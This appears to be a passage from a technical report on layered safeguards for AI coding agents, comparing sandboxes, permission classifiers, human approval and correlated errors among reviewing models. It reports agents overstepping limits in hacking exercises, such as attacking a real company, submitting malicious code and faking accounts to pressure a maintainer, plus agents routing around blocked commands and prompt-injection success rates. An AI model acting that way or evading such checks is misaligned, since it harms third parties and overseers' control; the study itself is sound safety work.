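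Strong isolation also makes it harder for a company's security staff to monitor the agent. Many companies run monitoring software on every computer to detect intrusions. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't see inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the monitoring out. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. A gate also produces records, which NVIDIA wants stored where the agent can't alter them. These records cover what the agent tried to do across the boundary, but little of what happened inside.

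Finally, every new capability needs configuring. When the team connects its agent to a calendar or a payment service, someone has to decide which operations to allow and where to keep the credential. That decision can go out of date, because the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does after the team has approved it. Anthropic advises developers to treat tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and to test them on fake data first.

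Operators may be tempted to leave permissive settings in place. According to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*, Azure SRE Agent starts with read-only access and needs approval for actions. Its network mode, however, defaults to "Unrestricted". Microsoft recommends that mode only for short tests without sensitive data, and advises companies to route production traffic through a network they control.

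NVIDIA recommends putting more work into configuration when the stakes are higher. For coding with disposable data, it asks for a restricted network, session recording and no production credentials. For an agent that changes live systems, it also asks for access limited to the agent's task, independent checks and a person's approval for high-impact actions.

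## The case for dividing responsibility among layers

Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA all use or recommend more than one layer, mostly as a precaution, because each layer has known gaps. Bensalem and colleagues go further in their May 2026 position paper, calling enforcement within a single layer "categorically insufficient", however carefully built, because some safety checks have to finish before some of the facts needed for other checks exist.

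### Three checks on a care robot

One example is a robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this request into a plan.

The user layer compares the plan with the request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that left out the water, or one that sent the robot into a room during rest hours or through a bathroom with its cameras on.

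The operational layer then reads the sensors and checks whether the surroundings match the conditions engineers certified the robot for. A clinical procedure is under way in room 15, so this layer removes that visit. The corridor to room 12 is dim but acceptable at low speed, so the layer sets a speed limit there.

The functional layer continuously checks the robot's movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm during a handover. In room 18, somebody has moved the furniture and blocked the delivery point, so the functional layer sends a new map of the obstacles to the upper layers, which can revise the plan.

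Bensalem and colleagues connect the layers with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states the conditions a component relies on and what will hold, with some probability, if those conditions are met. What one layer guarantees then becomes a condition that the next layer relies on.

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms, handles the water correctly and breaks no rules |
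| Operational | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot stays within certified conditions and under the speed limit |
| Functional | The operational layer's guarantee holds | The robot hits nobody, keeps its force under the limit, and corrects itself or stops if it breaks a limit |

The chain lets engineers test each layer separately and still draw some conclusions about the whole robot. But a guarantee no longer applies when its assumption fails. If engineers tested the motion controller for a dim corridor, the contract doesn't cover a dark one. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions drift, but they say nobody yet knows how to measure drift in an instruction's meaning the way one can measure drift in speed or distance.

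### Three checks or three components

In an appendix to the paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that a system needs at least three layers to meet three requirements: it must check intent before the robot observes anything, check the surroundings against real sensor readings, and check motion while the robot is moving. They then consider merging the layers two at a time. If one check covers intent and surroundings before the robot observes anything, it has to rely on a guess about the surroundings. If one check covers surroundings and motion, its assessment of the surroundings keeps changing as the robot moves, so the motion controller has no fixed assumption to work from. If one component covers intent and motion, it still has to check them at different times.

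One component could do all three checks. Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that such a component is itself "a three-layer architecture with internal boundaries hidden from external inspection". With this reply, they concede most of their claim. If any program that checks the right things at the right times counts as three layers, then the proof shows that the robot needs three checks at three times, but leaves open whether they belong in one program or in three.

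The remaining argument for dividing responsibility is that each layer can be audited separately. An inspector who sees only a final verdict can't measure how often each check fails, and so can't calculate how safe the whole chain is. This is a good practical reason to keep the boundaries between layers visible, though a single program that recorded the result of each of the three checks would provide much of the same benefit.

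The requirement to check intent first is also stricter than the reason given for it. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the check must come first because a robot often can't undo what it has done. That justifies checking before the robot acts, but not before it looks around, which is usually harmless. In the branch cleanup, nobody can tell whether the agent has understood "old branches" until it has listed the branches, so a check that had to finish before then would have almost no evidence to use.

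Dividing safety into three layers also suits robots better than software. A branch deletion is complete as soon as the server accepts it, so there is no movement to supervise, which leaves only the user's intent and the server's state to check.

The paper's layers also do not correspond to the model, the harness and the gates. Bensalem and colleagues consider only safeguards outside the weights, not training, and a harness could perform both the check on intent and the check on surroundings. They call learned safety complementary to contracts but think it unlikely to replace them, because of certification requirements. They also concede that checks in sequence take time, and that a layer that blocked every action would count as safe under their scheme. The paper is therefore a good argument for checking at several moments, but it gives little help in deciding which part of an AI agent should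 do the checking.

### When every layer has to work

On the care robot, each layer guards something different, so a single failure can cause harm. Suppose each of three layers works 99 percent of the time. If a failure in one layer doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, all three work at once about 97 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970).

Dropping the assumption of independence changes little. In the worst case, the layers never fail on the same run, so they spoil 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 percent of runs and leave 97 percent intact. Overlap helps here because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs. If all three layers always fail on the same runs, 99 percent stay intact.

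Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose layers have success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The robot's overall success rate is 0.77 in the worst case and 0.787 if the layers fail independently. They estimate 0.857 if the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, making the lower layers' work easier. Improving the other layers can't easily make up for a weak one. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer's success rate to 0.75, the worst case falls to 0.62, and raising both of the other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

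One of the paper's formulas is wrong, which matters to anyone who might use it to certify a system. The formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to a worst-case value, and the paper presents the sum as a safe lower bound. But the sum overcounts runs on which all three layers fail, so it is an upper bound. In the paper's example, the supposed lower bound is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826.

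### When layers back each other up

Defence in depth usually means using several safeguards against the same harm, so that the harm happens only if all of them fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the oldest principle in the field but says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

The usual estimate multiplies the miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions would together miss 1 percent, but only if their misses are independent. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the general formula is

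P(both miss) = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same actions.

| Each layer misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if φ = 0.3 | Both miss if they fail on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 1% |

Assuming independence understates the combined miss rate by a larger factor as the layers improve. With a correlation of 0.3, two layers that each miss 10 percent will both miss about four times as often as multiplication predicts. If each misses 1 percent, they will both miss about thirty times as often as predicted. A company that multiplies several small miss rates to get a tiny one is therefore assuming independence where it distorts the result most.

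Backup layers also add false alarms. If either of two layers can block an action, and each blocks 5 percent of harmless actions, together they block between 5 and 10 percent of them.

Two layers back each other up only against harms that both can stop. Uchibeke points out that a sandbox can stop code from damaging files or sending data out, but doesn't enforce a spending limit or a list of approved recipients. A payment policy enforces both, but can't stop an attack on the operating system's kernel. If an agent with both safeguards tries to pay the wrong company through an approved service, only the payment policy can block the payment.

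### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to create independent backups. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the versions run side by side and vote on the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

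Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

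Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs would have been about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

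Two checks can both miss a dangerous action more often than their separate miss rates would suggest, simply because some actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy to recognise and neither check ever misses them, while each check misses 20 percent of the hard half. Each check then misses 10 percent overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 percent. But even if the checks' misses within the hard half are independent, both miss 4 percent of that half, which is 2 percent of all dangerous actions.

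Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. They concluded that redundancy may deliver less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where lives depend on software, the required reliability is so high that no experiment could justify assuming failures are independent. But checks on AI agents miss often enough that a few hundred test cases can show whether their misses overlap.

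Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents using models from several companies, and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

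Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. But most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, while at the 95th percentile single programs failed 429 times and trios 419. Voting did little to correct the mistake that many of the programs shared.

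### One language model checking another

Companies now often use one language model to check another, as Anthropic does in auto mode. The two models can make the same mistakes even if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

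*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Polling more models does not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A gate that lets any one reviewer block an action could stop a harmful action that only one reviewer caught and a majority vote would allow, but it would also block a safe action whenever any reviewer raised a false alarm.

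Unlike these studies, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested one model inspecting another's finished work, using 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7 percent. The outside model may have been a better reviewer, rather than diversity having helped, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also discarded one batch of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not verify the rest, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

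*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents. Yang tested four language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed pattern-matching rules on the text of proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of those. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but both did so 5.2 percent of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed more than either judge, 13.4 percent, but the rules combined with one of those judges missed only 1.3 percent, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

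When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The rules missed about 12 percent of the same actions, no higher than their usual miss rate. Changing the kind of check reduced shared misses more than changing the vendor did. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with each other.

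A layer's own score was also a poor guide to what it would add to the other layers. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But every group of three judges had already caught the cases that the extra rules caught.

These results favour combining different kinds of check, but they don't justify multiplying miss rates. The test cases came from the same project as the rules. The rules missed 52.9 percent of a group of cloud and infrastructure cases they weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky scripts, the rules and the judges overlapped much more, about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang writes that the study did not establish independence, and no attacker took part. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, then try to get past the judge separately.

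Yang also leaves open why judges fail together. Hard cases explain 32 to 62 percent of the excess overlap in their misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven defences around a single model and found that difficulty accounted for 71 to 83 percent of the association between their misses. If hard cases are the main cause, replacing one judge with another will help less than finding a check for which those cases are easy. Both studies recommend testing the safeguards together, because separate tests can't show how much their misses overlap.

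### When a safeguard counts as independent

The chemical industry uses a method called layer of protection analysis to decide how much credit a backup deserves. Engineers estimate how often a fault, such as a stuck valve, will start an accident, then reduce the estimate for each safeguard that would stop it. To earn full credit as an independent protection layer, a safeguard must be able to prevent the accident by itself. It must not depend on whatever started the accident or on any other safeguard already counted, and somebody must be able to test and audit it. If a tank overflows because its level sensor has stuck, an alarm that uses the same sensor earns no credit, however reliable the alarm is.

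The same rules would shorten many lists of agent safeguards. In the branch case, an administrator's login gets past both the server rule against deletions and the credential without the right to delete, so the two count as one layer against that failure. A list of forbidden commands and a reviewing classifier work differently, but if the harness calls both, a fault that makes it skip its checks disables both.

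A second model reviewing the first would rarely be a fully independent check either. In Yang's test, adding a second judge halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them to about an eighth. Auto mode removes one cause of shared errors by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make the same mistake. Hiding them can't remove errors that both models learned in training.

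Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that one language model may serve several layers in their own design, so a single failure could affect all of them. They write that using a different model for each layer would help only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer would still be processing the same plan. They have more confidence in checking the robot's motion with a separate model of its physics, which shares nothing with the language model that wrote the plan.

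## How often each layer fails or is bypassed

Any estimate of how well several layers work together starts from how often each one fails by itself. A check can miss a dangerous action by classifying it as harmless, or the action can bypass the check by taking effect through a route that never reaches it. Published figures often combine misses and bypasses, even though a team reduces misses by making the check more accurate and bypasses by closing the routes around it.

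### People who approve each action

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic had a research vendor test how well people review permission prompts. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

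The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

Having a person check what the classifier allowed would also have helped little. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their refusals would still have left 110 misses. By comparison, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved.

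The study's design probably favors auto mode somewhat. The testers were hired to work on a mock project in which they had no stake. Programmers whose own data or live system is at risk may read more carefully and do better than the testers' 13.6 percent. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like ordinary work. Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the post announcing the new default. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

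The 97 percent approval rate in Anthropic's usage data is limited evidence that reviewers are inattentive, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of prompts.

In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions bypass human approval by starting in a mode that turns the prompts off, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Some of the sessions without prompts may run in a container, where working that way is reasonable. In the rest, human approval fails completely because Claude Code never asks for it.

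Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

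### Auto mode's errors

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported how the mode's classifier performed on three sets of actions. In 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17 percent of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions.

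Anthropic could have had fewer misses by using only the fast first stage, which missed 6.6 percent of the real actions and 1.8 percent of the artificial ones. Adding the second stage roughly tripled the misses but cut false alarms to about a twentieth.

Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most realistic of the three. But it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

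Apollo Research's test, in which auto mode's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, used artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic to help it improve the classifier, and withheld others. Of the withheld attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic was given. However, Anthropic's announcement includes no false alarm rate for the improved version.

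The highest published miss rate comes from a study outside the company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing leftover build files, according to Machine Heart's summary of the work, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of those 142 and let 115 through, a miss rate of 81 percent.

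Part of the gap between 81 and 17 percent arises because the classifier doesn't see every action. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses bypassed the classifier, so improving its judgment would not have stopped them. It judged and allowed the other 64.

Differences in the test cases explain most of the remaining gap between the two results. Among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues had deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, so that a vague request hardly distinguished them, while Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee or a reviewer had already recognised as wrong. Ji and colleagues therefore think their result measures a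 different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

Their breakdown shows that auto mode missed 94.4 percent of unauthorised actions when the task concerned a single object and 77.6 percent when it concerned a large group, so it was better at catching a bulk deletion than the deletion of one wrong branch. In high-risk environments it flagged more actions overall, and false alarms rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the repository. Even so, a team whose engineers often type things like "clean up old branches" should plan for a miss rate well above 17 percent.

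Two other outside tests found the same limits. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call it received when the instruction came in the user's own message. Rehberger published an attack on auto mode in August 2026. It worked in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The response was to recommend both operating-system isolation and network limits.

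The classifier has also stopped serious mistakes. Inside Anthropic, it blocked Claude from killing processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running containers) and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier's errors and successes now affect more people than they did in August, because newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

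### The same agent with a safeguard on and off

A safeguard's miss rate doesn't show how much protection it adds, because the model might have declined the dangerous action anyway. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this contribution directly by running the same model, GLM-5.2, in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot, and switching one safeguard at a time on or off.

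Each of the 23 programming tasks contains a legitimate job and planted material meant to lead the agent into doing something harmful, such as deleting a table or sending out a key. After each of the 2,500 trials, fixed programs checked the files, databases and network traffic, so the score didn't depend on a model's judgment. "Attack success" in the table is the share of checks for harm that found it.

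| Safeguard | Attack success without it | With it | Task checks passed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reviews permission requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
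| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Distrust of the project's own settings | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each row uses different tasks, so the table doesn't show that a list of forbidden commands is safer than a list of allowed ones. A forbidden list does well when it includes the harmful commands used in the test. The rows are more useful for comparing how many attacks each defense stopped with how it affected legitimate work. Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked legitimate work, and almost all the task checks lost under it required a connection. The forbidden list improved the agent's work, because some reports had been failing their checks when the agent copied secret keys into them.

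Results varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limits on file locations reduced attack success to zero in Codex CLI and in gptme, an open-source harness, but left it at 97.5 percent in Claude Code. With the same reviewing model turned on in each product, attack success ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7 percent in Codex CLI, presumably because the harnesses differ in which actions they submit for approval. Qwen Code's zero came with a loss of usefulness, since it passed only half of the task checks.

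Zhu and colleagues also saw bypasses. In one trial, the harness rejected an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it through a route the rules allowed. In another trial, the agent finished the same task without using the program, so the program was not necessary.

Many safeguards aren't on in the first place. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations, of which 109 work only if the user turns them on. (One of the ten, automatic approval, removes a protection, so for that one being off is the safer default.)

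This is the broadest comparison of harness safeguards here, and Anthropic had no part in it, but it used only one model, GLM-5.2. Customers normally run Claude Code with Claude, which may resist the planted material more often, so the Claude Code figures don't predict what those customers would see.

### The model under attack

On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 percent of the time. When the attacker gets 100 attempts and can adapt them, the rate rises to between 5 and 6 percent. Persistence alone could produce a rise of that size. If each attempt had an independent chance of 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

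1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percent. A rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to the safety of an agent that an attacker can reach repeatedly, for instance one that reads incoming email all day.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test newer models with and without a reviewer. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. Each scenario contained hidden instructions for the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03 percent with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

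For Claude, then, the model itself stopped nearly all the attempts. If the 0.09 percent covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and none is too small to show what auto mode contributed. The OpenAI figures are more informative about the harness, because the reviewer there cut successes from 137 to 42.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, rather than the models tested, so the test is more comparable to the single-attempt figure than to the one for persistent attackers. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly after the test, which could change the result.

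### When a model acts against its own answer

An agent may also do harm without any attacker, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. AISI was testing models on hacking challenges with live internet access and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Its incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), records 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the internet in 122 attempts, with no known harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The model described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

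AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, started from the record of that run just before the attack. In long tasks the harness periodically replaces the session history with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue from each edited version, with another model inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the internet. From the same versions, they separately asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

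After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent). The explicit prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred one.

Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. These results weaken a common form of evidence for the model layer, because a model may give the right answer when a developer asks what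 it would do and still act differently as an agent.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32, Opus 4.8 in 8, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7, Opus 5 in 1 and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low rates may understate the risk. Newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may have become better at recognising tests, better behaved, or both. GPT-5.5 reached zero mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, or expected to, and it may do worse where an attack is easier. GPT-6 Astra's high rate may overstate the risk, since it correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. All the models ran without cyber safeguards on tasks that called for hacking,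 so none of these rates applies to an agent tidying up branches.

### Gaps in the outer boundary

Nobody has published miss rates for sandboxes and network limits comparable to those for auto mode. The evidence is mostly individual incidents, and in most of them the boundary worked as configured.

The phishing exercise, in which Claude leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs, tested the model itself. It shows what an agent without an outer boundary may do when someone deceives its user. The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When Anthropic staff shared it in an internal chat, someone pointed out that other agents read that chat.

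The leak through an approved address was a boundary failure. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account. Cowork must contact Anthropic to work, so the network rules allowed that address and the check approved the transfer. Anthropic now inspects this traffic and rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credential.

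Timing caused another group of failures. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, the code ran when a developer opened a project someone else had written, before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder, so the prompt couldn't protect even a careful user. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings.

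In the most serious incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, involving seven runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the first three cases to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment. AISI had turned internet access on deliberately.

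In a hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and in four runs it attacked the real company. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted live records. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Ordinary coding work carries a similar risk, since Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database.

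Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage, publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then using credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its own attack once it identified the systems as real, but it usually continued in replays from the same session, so the model layer's apparent success may have been luck.

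Anthropic also tested which of its other safeguards would have helped. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three cases Anthropic examined in depth, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too.

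These cases don't give a failure rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Neither total shows how often a boundary was open. Anthropic and AISI (2026) conclude that a test environment has to prevent harm no matter how the model behaves, though Anthropic adds that the model should also behave well when the environment fails.

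### Comparing the rates

Sorting these figures from lowest to highest would not give a ranking of the layers, because they measure different stages of an accident. For an agent with a reviewer and an outer boundary, the chance of harm on a given occasion is

P(harm) = P(agent attempts it) × P(reviewer misses it) × P(boundary permits it)

where each later probability applies only to actions that got through the earlier stages. Anthropic's 17 percent estimates the middle term alone. Trajectory Labs' zero covers the first two terms together, and its attacks rarely got past the first. Auto mode can therefore miss one dangerous action in six and still come through 720 attacks untouched.

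The measured failure rate of even a single layer depends heavily on the test. Auto mode missed 5.7 percent of artificial data leaks, 11 percent of the commands in the tester study and 81 percent of the unauthorised actions in Ji and colleagues' test. Results for the models vary just as widely. In AISI's simulated challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack in 1 percent of runs or fewer. In Anthropic's simulation, which offered no legitimate solution, both took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, and Mythos 5 did so in roughly 80 percent. A company that wants to know its own failure rate has to test its agent on the kinds of request it handles.

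Anthropic, which sells the products, ran or paid for most of these tests, and nearly all the boundary incidents come from its own disclosures. Outsiders reported the worst results for auto mode, but they built their tests to find weaknesses, so the contrast isn't evidence that Anthropic's numbers are false. Anthropic has also published results that embarrass it, including the 24 of 25. Other vendors may disclose less, so a lack of published failures doesn't show that their agents fail less often. Zhu and colleagues could not tell from public material whether closed-source harnesses had a safeguard, or had it on by default, in 69 of 130 cases.

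| Layer tested | Test | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 hired testers | 86.4% missed | Research vendor, for Anthropic |
| People | Interactive sessions that start with prompts off | 25% | Anthropic, usage data |
| Harness (auto mode) | The same 1,053 commands | 11% missed | Anthropic |
| Harness (auto mode) | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed | Anthropic |
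| Harness (auto mode) | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |
| Harness (auto mode) | 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% false alarms | Anthropic |
| Harness (auto mode) | Artificial attacks in real sessions | 12% missed, then 7% after changes | Apollo Research, for Anthropic |
| Harness (auto mode) | 128 requests with unclear scope | 81% missed; 70.3% of those the classifier saw | Ji and colleagues |
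| Harness (six products) | Planted attacks, without and with a reviewing model | 95.6% and 29.2% succeeded | Zhu and colleagues |
| Model | 720 injection attempts per model, permission checks off | 0.09% succeeded against Claude models, 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
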